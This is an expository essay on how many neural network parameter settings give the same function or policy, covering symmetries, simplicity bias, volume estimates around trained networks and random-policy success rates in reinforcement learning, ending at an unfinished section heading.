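# How many network parameters give the same behaviour, and which policies training finds

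## How network parameters become behaviour and outcomes

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function called its activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, written w. An engineer chooses the architecture, which is the layout of the units. Training then adjusts the parameters in many small steps so that the network scores better on some measure. Parameter counts range from a few thousand in small networks to billions or more in large language models.

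Many different parameter settings produce exactly the same function. Different functions can lead to the same actions in every situation that comes up, and different actions can lead to the same result. A network's score therefore leaves much about the network undetermined. This matters for predicting what training will produce, because two networks with equal training scores may behave quite differently in situations that training never covered. Which behaviour training produces may depend on how many parameter settings lead to it.

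### Policies, trajectories and return

In reinforcement learning a network learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each step it receives an observation o and outputs a probability for every available action a. This mapping from observations to probabilities is its policy, π_w(a | o). One episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states, observations and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

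*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a small environment with a "mouse" and a piece of "cheese" on an open grid of 11 × 11 cells, surrounded by a wall. The mouse can move in four directions, and it stays where it is if it moves into the wall. The only reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ, a mouse that reaches the cheese after T steps has a return of γ^(T−1), and one that reaches the time limit first has a return of 0.

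The probability of a trajectory splits into a part that belongs to the environment and a part that belongs to the network:

q_w(τ) = q_env(τ) × π_w(a₁ | o₀) × π_w(a₂ | o₁) × …

The factor q_env(τ) accounts for the starting position and the effects of each move. The expected return R(w) is the average return over all trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. The regret, G(w) = R_max − R(w), is how far the expected return falls below the best achievable value. Because the grid has only 121 × 120 = 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, Elliott and colleagues can calculate R(w) and G(w) exactly, which is rarely possible in other settings.

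Training follows the gradient of R(w), the direction in parameter space along which expected return climbs fastest. One of the earliest methods of this kind, REINFORCE, rests on the identity

∇R(w) = E[ r(τ) × Σ_t ∇ log π_w(a_t | o_{t−1}) ],

where r(τ) is the return and E stands for the average over trajectories. The environment's factor has dropped out, because it does not depend on w. The algorithm therefore needs no model of the environment: it runs some episodes, records the returns, and shifts the parameters so that, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, actions that lead to high returns become more probable. The signal is crude. In the basic version, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, every action in an episode gets credit in proportion to the same total, so a pointless detour on the way to the cheese gains as much as the final step. Elliott and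 colleagues use the usual refinement, which credits an action only with reward that comes after it.

All this amounts to a chain of maps:

parameters → policy → trajectories → outcome → return

An outcome is a summary of what happened, such as the set of states visited or the final state. The return depends on the outcome alone only if the summary includes everything the reward depends on, which in the grid is the final cell and the number of steps.

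Every arrow in this chain is a many-to-one (non-injective) map, meaning that different inputs can give the same output. The set of all parameters that lead to one particular output is called a fibre. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses the word for the parameters that realize a given function, but it can also be used for those that give a particular outcome or return, as long as the writer specifies which is meant. In a fixed environment, two parameter settings with the same policy have the same distribution of trajectories and therefore the same expected return, but settings with the same expected return often have different policies. The fibres are therefore nested, and the fibre of a return is the largest, a union of the fibres of many policies.

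We measure the size of a set of parameters by its volume, which is the share of parameter space it takes up under a stated probability distribution. That distribution is usually the initialization, which supplies the random starting values for training.

### Different parameters, same function

Swapping two hidden units (units between the input and the output) in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change what the network computes. A layer of 64 hidden units has 64! possible orderings, about 1.3 × 10^89, and each is a different point in parameter space if no two units are duplicates. Adding a second layer of 64 units squares the number of orderings.

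The parameters of a ReLU unit can also be rescaled continuously without changing the network's function. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 3x + 1) and the next layer multiplies the result by 4. Doubling the unit's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight gives 2 × max(0, 6x + 2), which equals the original 4 × max(0, 3x + 1) for every x. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so each unit adds one direction in which the parameters can change without affecting the function. Permutation works with any activation, but rescaling requires that multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that sigmoid and tanh units lack this property. A tanh unit allows only a sign flip, in which its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights all change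 sign, and 64 such units have 2^64 combinations of flips.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many more of these symmetries. For example, the attention mechanism in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, multiplies a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the product unchanged. For an attention head with 64-dimensional queries and keys, this gives 64² = 4,096 directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the output.

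Different parameters can also give the same behaviour when some units do nothing. Beyond the first layer, a ReLU unit receives only non-negative numbers from the ReLU units below it. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it outputs zero for every input, so its outgoing weights can take any value. Its incoming weights and bias can also vary, as long as they stay negative. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe the general case, in which the function depends on only part of the network and the remaining parameters can vary freely.

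In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, permutation and rescaling account for all the redundancy at almost every parameter setting. Deeper networks can have more. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) identifies four mechanisms that produce this further redundancy, but also proves that, in suitable architectures, a set of parameters with positive volume has none of it. Zhao and colleagues report that, in that paper's experiments, the chance of having no hidden symmetry rose with layer width and fell with depth. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which every pair of consecutive layers, taken separately, determines its parameters up to permutation and rescaling, but the whole network does not. Inspecting a network layer by layer therefore doesn't always reveal its redundancy. The amount of redundancy also varies across parameter space, and this variation turns out to matter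 more than the 10^89.

### A policy with two parameters

The smallest useful example has one state, two actions and two parameters, w1 and w2. The policy takes action A with probability σ(w1·w2) and action B otherwise, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is a network with two weights in sequence, and its behaviour depends only on their product.

Every point on the curve w1·w2 = c therefore gives the same policy. With c = 2, the policy chooses A about 88% of the time, whether the parameters are (1, 2), (2, 1), (0.1, 20) or (−1, −2). The curve is a hyperbola with two branches, and we can get from any point on it to any other by multiplying w1 by some non-zero number and dividing w2 by the same number, so the rescaling symmetry accounts for the entire fibre of this policy.

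The fibre has a different shape when c = 0, a fair coin toss between A and B. It consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Rescaling can move a point along its own axis, but it can't move (0, 1) to (1, 0), or either of them to (0, 0). When w1 is zero, w2 can take any value without changing the behaviour, much like the outgoing weight of a dead unit. So even with two parameters, one fibre can differ in shape from its neighbours and contain redundancy that rescaling doesn't account for.

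### Different functions, same behaviour in training

A reward can shape a policy directly only on observations that occur in training. Suppose the cheese is always in the top-left corner of the grid during training. The cheese never moves during an episode, so the network encounters at most 120 of the 14,520 states (under 1%). A policy that walks to the cheese and a policy that walks to the top-left corner take the same actions in all 120. Their trajectories and returns in training are therefore identical, and further training on those levels could not distinguish them by return. The two policies would go to different places if the cheese were elsewhere.

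Zhao and colleagues call the corresponding freedom in parameter space a data-dependent symmetry. This is a transformation that preserves the network's output on a given batch of data but may change it elsewhere. In a network whose first layer has a separate weight for every cell, the weight for the input "cheese in the central cell" multiplies zero in each of the 120 training states, so its value does not affect the return. Its gradient is also zero, so plain gradient training leaves it at its initial value.

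Behaviour that the reward does not constrain is still not completely free. Elliott and colleagues use a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of the grid. Weights that detect cheese in the corner therefore also respond to cheese in the centre, however the later layers use that response. A network's behaviour on unseen inputs depends on such weight sharing, the initialization and the path of training, but not directly on the return.

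### Different behaviour, same outcome and return

If the mouse starts in the bottom-right corner and the cheese is in the top-left, the shortest route takes ten moves up and ten moves left. These moves can come in any order, so there are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 shortest routes. They all end in the same cell after 20 steps, with a return of γ^19. These trajectories therefore share one outcome if the outcome is defined as the final state, but not if it is defined as the set of cells visited.

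There are far more optimal policies than routes. In each of the 100 cells outside the top row and the left column, both "up" and "left" bring the mouse one step closer, and a policy can choose either move independently in each cell. This gives 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) deterministic policies that are optimal from every starting cell. A policy can also choose randomly between the two moves, with any probabilities in each cell, so the full set of optimal policies is continuous and has 100 dimensions.

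Policies that behave similarly can still have very different outcomes. In a 100-step task where a single wrong move is fatal, a policy that chooses correctly with probability 0.99 at each step survives about 37% of the time, while one with probability 0.97 survives about 5% of the time. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) criticises the habit of comparing policies by their immediate actions for this reason. Such a comparison does limit how far the visited states can differ, but the bound grows with the length of the episode.

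The last step, from outcome to return, discards more information. A mouse that runs out of time gets a return of 0 wherever it is, so sitting still, pacing up and down and walking into the wrong corner all have the same return. Averaging discards still more, because a policy that always succeeds on half the levels and never on the rest can have the same expected return as one that succeeds half the time on each. Different functions can also have the same loss in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers and a loss function measures its errors. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a loss that depends only on inner products between outputs, so rotating all the outputs together produces a different function with the same loss.

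In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) tested how far a policy's parameters can be compressed while preserving its behaviour. One of their environments was Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. They generated policy networks with random weights and kept the 10% whose actions differed most from those of their nearest neighbours. On these they trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first condenses its input to a few numbers and the second expands them again. They trained it to reproduce each policy's actions, but not necessarily its parameters. The strongest compression reduced 121,801 parameters to a single number.

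For the largest networks, policies recovered from that one number did as well as the original collection on the standard hill-climbing task. They reached 68 to 79% of the collection's performance on a task that rewards speed and 39 to 78% on one that rewards height. With three numbers, they reached about 100% on speed. Tenedini and colleagues conjecture that the dimension of the space of behaviours depends more on the environment than on the size of the network. That looks plausible for Mountain Car, but it is a toy environment, and the autoencoder could only learn behaviours that turned up among random networks, few of which did well on height. Fraschini and colleagues report that the method broke down on harder tasks such as Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and that they got better results by matching the states that policies visit. Neither experiment measures how many parameters produce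 each behaviour, which is a different question from how many dimensions the behaviours span.

### Policies that steer and policies that others can steer

One of two policies with equal return may be far easier to redirect than the other. A policy steers the world, or is goal-directed, if it brings about a particular kind of outcome across many starting points and environments. This is easy to confuse with being steerable, or retargetable, which means that a small change to the policy's parameters, internal activations or inputs makes it pursue a different outcome while it stays competent. The mouse that walks to the top-left corner from anywhere is goal-directed, and moving the cheese has no effect on it. The mouse that walks to the cheese is also goal-directed, but anyone who can move the cheese can choose where it goes.

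The essay *The ground of optimization* makes the same distinction for physical systems in general. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, but no microscopic change will make it roll to a different spot. A robot tasked with carrying a vase to a certain place is also an optimizing system, but changing a few of its memory registers is enough to make it take the vase elsewhere. A tree is in between, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require altering the genetic code in all its cells at once.

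Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a formal version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider a decision procedure with a setting θ and two sets of outcomes, A and B. In the simple form of the definition, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement of θ turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For example, suppose θ lists how much Pac-Man values being eaten by a ghost, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple, and he always goes for the outcome he values most. If that outcome is the ghost, swapping the ghost and cherry values makes him go for the cherry instead. A procedure that picks the ghost whatever θ is would not be retargetable.

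This definition does not require competence. Picking among the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, because no setting favours the ghost and so there is nothing to rearrange. θ also need not be the weights of a network. When Turner and Tadepalli discuss learning, they apply retargetability to the training process, which maps something like a reward function to a probability distribution over policies. That process can be thoroughly retargetable even if none of the policies it produces are. For example, training one mouse with the cheese always in the top-left corner and another with it always in the bottom-right may produce two mice that have different habits but both ignore the cheese.

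### Why redundancy alone predicts nothing

Even if a huge number of parameter settings produce a behaviour, training is not necessarily likely to find it, because other behaviours may have just as many. Suppose an architecture can produce N behaviours and the fibre of each takes up exactly 1/N of parameter space. Random parameters then produce each behaviour with probability 1/N, whether its fibre contains one setting or 10^89. Permutation comes close to this case, since every function whose 64 units all differ has the same number of permuted copies (64!).

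Biologists distinguish redundancy from phenotype bias. Redundancy means that many genotypes produce the same phenotype, the visible form of an organism. Phenotype bias, as *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* uses the term, means that some phenotypes also have far more genotypes behind them than others. For neural networks, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) likewise lists redundancy as one of several conditions for a bias towards simple outputs. Redundancy allows this bias because the probabilities of the outputs can differ when there are many more inputs than outputs.

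Whether they differ depends on redundancy that some parameter settings have and others lack. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues that symmetries fixed by the architecture are not very interesting because they are always present, and that the important ones are those a network can gain or lose as its parameters change. For example, when two hidden units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function, so a line of parameter settings is equivalent. This redundancy disappears as soon as the incoming weights differ.

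With the policy σ(w1·w2), some behaviours take up much more of the parameter space than others. Each fibre is a curve in a plane and has no area, so the comparison has to allow a small tolerance around it. If both weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of draws give a product within 0.01 of zero, where the policy is nearly a fair coin. Only 0.7% give a product within 0.01 of 0.5, where the policy picks A about 62% of the time. The first band has eight times the volume of the second, although the two cover almost equally wide ranges of policies. Tenedini and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance in practice. Random weights mostly gave them similar policies that explored little, so they had to filter their collection.

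Gradient training moves along a path instead of drawing parameters at random, so even unequal volumes would not determine which policies it finds. If action A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing, then R(w) = σ(w1·w2), and the gradient points in the direction (w2, w1). For very small steps, w1² − w2² stays constant during training because the changes in its two terms cancel. Runs that start at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) begin with the same policy, which picks A 73% of the time. When they pick A 95% of the time, the first is at about (1.73, 1.73) and the second at about (2.33, 1.29), so they again share a policy but are at different points on its fibre. A run that starts at (0, 0) never moves because the gradient there is zero, while a run that starts at (0, 1) trains normally, even though both start with a policy that picks A half the time.

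Constraints of this kind are common in larger networks, where rescaling symmetries lead to similar conserved quantities during training. However, Gegenfurtner and colleagues find that some of the symmetries arising from the composition of layers yield no conserved quantity. Where such a quantity exists, the starting point limits which parts of each fibre an optimizer can reach, and the volume of the unreachable parts does not affect that run.

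## How unevenly random parameters fall across behaviours

In the two-parameter example, random draws landed near a coin toss eight times as often as near a 62% preference for action A. In larger networks, common and rare behaviours can differ by many orders of magnitude. Researchers describe this imbalance with the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that randomly initialized parameters make the network compute the function f:

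P(f) = ∫ 1[w gives f] p(w) dw

Here p(w) is the probability density of the initialization, and the bracketed term is 1 if the parameters w give f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the volume of the fibre of f. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a probability before seeing any data. A network with continuous outputs can compute infinitely many functions, nearly all of them with probability zero. Most experiments therefore fix a finite list of inputs and treat two functions as the same if they give the same labels on that list.

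### A ceiling set by description length

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of 128 zeros has a very short program, while a record of 128 coin tosses usually has none much shorter than the record itself. If a general-purpose computer is fed random bits as its program, a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^−20 and a particular 100-bit program with probability 2^−100, so outputs with short programs appear far more often. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* illustrates this with monkeys typing at random in a programming language.

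A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, and random weights are not random programs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that covers a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs. For a network, the inputs of the map are parameter settings and the outputs are functions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of f in bits. The constants a and b depend on the architecture and the initialization but not on f. The constant a is positive and sets how fast the ceiling falls: with a = 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the largest probability a function can have. The constant b moves the whole ceiling up or down. (Dingle and colleagues write −b, which is only a difference of convention.)

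The rough argument is that anyone who knows the architecture and the initialization could in principle work out the probability P(f) of every function f and give each one a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A function with probability 1/1,024 would need about 10 bits, plus a description of the architecture. Every likely function therefore has a short description, provided the architecture itself is quick to describe. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* lists this among the conditions for simplicity bias, along with redundancy and a large number of outputs.

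A function can have a short description of some quite different kind and still be very improbable, so the argument does not work in reverse. Even a uniform distribution over all functions satisfies the bound for suitable constants, so the bound can show what form a bias would take but not whether a map is biased. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* examines outputs whose probability is far below the bound. These outputs come from unusually simple inputs, and since most inputs are complex, the total probability of such outputs is limited.

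No algorithm can compute K in general, so experiments usually substitute Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads a string from left to right and adds each new phrase to a dictionary, so a repetitive string needs only a small dictionary. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* notes that a and b can then be fitted from a modest number of samples.

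### Counting functions in a small network

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured P(f) in a network small enough for direct counting. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network can produce almost all of these functions with only about 2,000 parameters.

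They drew between 10^7 and 10^10 random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions came up again and again, whereas if every function were equally likely, even 10^10 draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The frequencies closely followed a Zipf law, in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r), so the most common function takes up about 1% of parameter space. Changing the distribution of the parameters made very little difference.

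Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimate, by extrapolation, that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude. At most about ten of those can be measured directly from 10^10 draws, and the rest assume that the same law holds for some 10^38 functions that nobody has sampled. The evidence linking probability to complexity is stronger. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and probability also correlated with the length of the shortest Boolean expression for the function. The team found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs, using a complexity measure that estimates how densely the network's decision boundaries are packed.

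Random parameters may therefore fit the training data after only a few tries if the function behind the data is simple enough, as *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

### Why one simple function can be likely and simple functions rare

A random network can still usually compute something complex, even when each simple function is more likely than each complex one. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and the total probability of a complexity level is the number of functions at that level times the probability of each. If P(f) falls exactly as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level is equally likely. If it falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), higher levels are more likely. A single function of complexity 120 is then 2^90 times less likely than a single function of complexity 20, but functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times more likely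 than functions of complexity 20.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, adjusted this balance by changing σ_w, the standard deviation of the initial weights. They used the same seven-input problem, but with ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. When σ_w is small, such networks are in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, and when it is large, they are in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow. Earlier experiments used ReLU units, for which the prior hardly responds to σ_w, so they had no easy way to weaken the bias.

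At σ_w = 1, P(f) fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so the total probability was spread almost evenly over complexity levels. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that almost all random networks were complex.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks from both initializations on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and choosing among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8 on simple target functions, but both did badly on very complex ones. In another experiment, they discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit, errors rose steadily for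 a learner that picked among the fitting functions with equal probability. Errors changed little for the network with σ_w = 1, because the complex functions available to it were too unlikely to affect its errors much.

Larger σ_w also led to worse results on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Changing σ_w changes both the prior and the starting point of training, so these comparisons alone cannot show that volume determines what training finds.

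### Simple by which measure, and in which architecture?

Not all neural networks are biased towards simplicity. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures and recorded each network's output on a regular grid of inputs. When a network has two inputs, the result can be viewed as a greyscale image. They scored each function's complexity by the average frequency of the waves that add up to it, the average order of the polynomials that do so, and how well Lempel-Ziv compression shrinks it.

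ReLU networks almost always produced smooth, low-frequency functions, whatever the network's depth or the size of its weights. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations produced much more complex functions as the weights grew or layers were added. Complexity was reduced by residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and by layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range. Multiplying internal signals together increased complexity. The number of units per layer had no effect.

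Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, by making its parameters the strengths and offsets of a fixed set of waves. With random parameters, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent can train it as easily as any other network, but they found it useless in practice because it did not generalize.

The same components mattered in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Given random weights and a single random token (a word or word fragment) as a prompt, it produced fairly repetitive sequences of 100 tokens. Switching its activation function to ReLU made the sequences even simpler, and switching to tanh or sine made them more complex. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on activations designed to favour complex functions, and evidence that transformers are so strongly biased towards simple functions that researchers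 can construct noisy data sets these models fail to learn.

The choice of complexity measure is a deeper problem. Consider parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. A very short program computes it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But flipping any single input changes the answer, so parity is maximally complex by measures based on frequency or sensitivity. Teney and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a closely related task, sums with remainders. ReLU networks solved only the version with the slowest-changing pattern; on the other two, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new cases. Some networks with other activations solved all three once their sensitivity was tuned. So random networks, at least those with ReLU activations, favour a kind of regularity that often, but not always, goes with a short program, rather than short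 programs as such.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier measures that researchers have also defined simplicity as a nearly straight decision boundary, or as dependence on only a few directions in the input. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) remarks that compression measures are popular largely because they give a concrete way to compare functions. The three measures in *Neural Redshift* agreed closely, which suggests that the finding for ReLU networks does not depend on any one of them. But measures that agree on average can still differ widely on particular functions, such as parity, and we cannot tell in advance from any measure whether, say, "walk to the cheese" is simpler than "walk to the corner".

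### Measuring the volume around one trained network

Counting how often random parameters give the same function works only if a function turns up more than once, which never happens with a language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead starts from a trained network and estimates the volume of the parameters around it that give almost identical behaviour.

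The method compares the outputs of the original network, called the anchor, with those of an altered copy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are the same. A copy counts as equivalent if its average divergence over a set of inputs stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Changing a 50:50 prediction to about 57:43 gives a divergence of 0.01 nats. The method doesn't use correct answers, so it also works for networks that perform badly. The neighbourhood consists of every parameter setting that a straight line from the anchor can reach without crossing the cutoff.

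To find the neighbourhood's volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick many random directions in parameter space and search along each for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. In two dimensions, the area is π times the average of r², and in n dimensions, the volume is a constant times the average of r^n. In some directions the divergence never reaches the cutoff, for instance when a weight belongs to a pixel that is blank in every image, and the volume would then be infinite. They therefore weight each point by its probability density at initialization, which turns the volume into the probability of drawing a network from the neighbourhood.

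Volume is hard to estimate this way because the method averages r^n over random directions, where r is the distance to the boundary and n is the number of parameters. In the smallest network tested, which has 4,810 parameters, a direction in which the boundary is 1% further away contributes about 10^21 times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume lies in rare directions where the boundary is far away, and random sampling misses them. Suppose half the semi-axes of an ellipsoid have length 1 and the other half have length 10. In 1,000 dimensions, almost every random direction gives r ≈ 1.4, while a ball with the same volume would have a radius of about 3.2. The typical estimate is then too small by a factor of roughly 10^350.

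Preconditioning reduces this error. Scherlis and Belrose multiply each random direction by a matrix that tilts it towards flatter directions, where parameters can move further before behaviour changes. They then correct the average for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they build the matrix from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. Because the estimates vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, they can serve as lower bounds, and a larger estimate is almost certainly better.

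For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate a probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a number with about 360 million zeros. This is equivalent to a factor of about 400 billion per parameter. The estimate covers only one neighbourhood of the fibre. Including permuted copies would hardly change it, because a layer of 1,024 units has about 10^2,640 orderings, which adds only 2,640 to an exponent of −360 million. Other regions of parameter space with the same behaviour could matter more, but the method does not look for them.

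The volume shrank rapidly at the start of Pythia's training and smoothly afterwards. Scherlis and Belrose expected it to shrink, because the negative logarithm of the volume is roughly the amount of information needed to specify the network's behaviour, which should increase as the network learns.

They also compared two 3.4-million-parameter versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and the other, the "poisoned" network, with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the ordinary training data but generalized worse. It had the larger volume for much of training, probably because the extra term slowed its learning, but its volume dropped below the other's after about 30,000 steps. Around the same time, its loss on ordinary unseen images and its loss on the separate set diverged sharply.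 Scherlis and Belrose attribute the drop in volume to overfitting. They also found the difference in volume when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two networks perform equally well.

No one knows how close these estimates come to the true volumes. On the smallest network, preconditioning with the full matrix of second derivatives, which would be ideal if the neighbourhood were an exact ellipsoid, worked hardly better than no preconditioning. Using only the matrix's diagonal worked much better, and Scherlis and Belrose could not explain why. The comparison between the two ConvNeXt networks is also between lower bounds, so the true volumes could be in the opposite order if the method misses more of one neighbourhood than of the other. However, the order was the same with and without preconditioning, and earlier work on small networks found the same order with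 a related method, which is somewhat reassuring.

### How many random policies succeed

In reinforcement learning, many different functions can earn the same high return, so good policies might be common even if each exact policy is extremely rare. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) measured how common they are in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. They drew 10,000 sets of weights from a standard normal distribution, ran each resulting policy for 20 episodes without any training, and recorded its average score. The share of policies above a given score estimates the volume of parameters that achieve it.

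They used five classic control tasks, with networks that had either no hidden layer or one or two hidden layers of four units. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, over 3% of the networks with no hidden layer solved the task. At that rate, 100 guesses have about a 95% chance of including a solution. The other tasks were harder, as the best average scores show:

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best of 10,000, no hidden layer | Best of 10,000, two hidden layers | Tenth best, two hidden layers (approx.) |
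|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Mountain Car, continuous throttle | 90 | 0.0 | 96.1 | 73.5 |
| Mountain Car | −110 | −120.2 | −123.3 | −149.2 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −60 | −75.6 | −76.0 | −81.4 |
| Pendulum (swing up and hold) | −140 | −811.6 | −635.3 | −939.5 |

When none of 10,000 random policies reaches a given score, the share that would reach it is probably below about 0.03%. That share depends on the task and the architecture, and heavily on what counts as success. In the standard Mountain Car task, a policy loses one point per step and scores −200 if it never reaches the top. None of the random policies was fast enough to count as solving the task, but at least ten with two hidden layers regularly reached the top. When Oller and colleagues added biases to the same networks, the tenth-best score dropped to −200, so almost none of the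 policies reached it.

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, tried to turn such samples into a single measure of how easy a task is. Policy information capacity (PIC) is the mutual information between a policy's parameters and its return R:

PIC = H(R) − E_w[ H(R | w) ]

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the return of a randomly drawn policy, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once the parameters are known. If half of all policies always score 1 and the other half always score 0, PIC is 1 bit. If every policy scores 1 or 0 with equal probability, the overall distribution of returns is the same, but PIC is zero because the parameters make no difference. A variant, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was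 optimal. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the best return and η sets how strict the standard is.

Neither PIC nor POIC measures the volume of successful policies. PIC is about 0.011 bits if one policy in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest always fail, and also if one in 1,000 always fails and the rest always succeed. POIC has the same symmetry when η is very small.

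POIC nevertheless did well in the original tests. Furuta and colleagues sampled 56,000 policies from 56 combinations of architecture and initialization, and ran each for 1,000 episodes on a dozen standard tasks. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with the average performance of a range of learning algorithms on the same tasks, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the random policies' returns. A simpler score, based on how well the random policies performed, had a correlation of just 0.14, so even on these small benchmarks the success of random guessing was a poor guide to the success of training.

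Later work casts doubt on POIC as well. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested both measures on simulated robot arms whose order of difficulty was known in advance. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm of the same length with one, and a gradual reward, which grows as the arm nears its target, is easier to learn from than one given only on arrival. Training runs confirmed both expectations. But by PIC, the two-joint arm was the easiest of three with the gradual reward (4.20, against 4.15 and 4.01 for arms with one joint). By POIC, the two-joint arm was easier with the reward given only on arrival than with the gradual one, although a standard algorithm could not solve the arrival-only version without extra help.

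The trouble with PIC may come partly from how researchers estimate it. Nkhumise and colleagues sorted returns into 100,000 bins but ran only 500 episodes per policy. An entropy estimated from 500 episodes cannot exceed ln 500, about 6.2 nats, while the entropy of returns pooled across policies can reach ln 100,000, about 11.5. A task with finely graded returns could therefore get a PIC of several nats even if the parameters had no effect.

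Nkhumise and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Sampling from a fixed distribution mostly measures poor policies, whereas training keeps moving to new parts of parameter space. With the gradual reward, none of their 10,000 random policies had an average return near the maximum, although many did well in single episodes that happened to start close to the target. They suggest repeating the sampling around the current parameters as training proceeds. Furuta and colleagues had already tried this on a toy problem with three parameters, using an algorithm that improves a group of random policies together. Runs that began where POIC was low improved slowly at first, then sped up when the group reached a region where POIC was high.

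## Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

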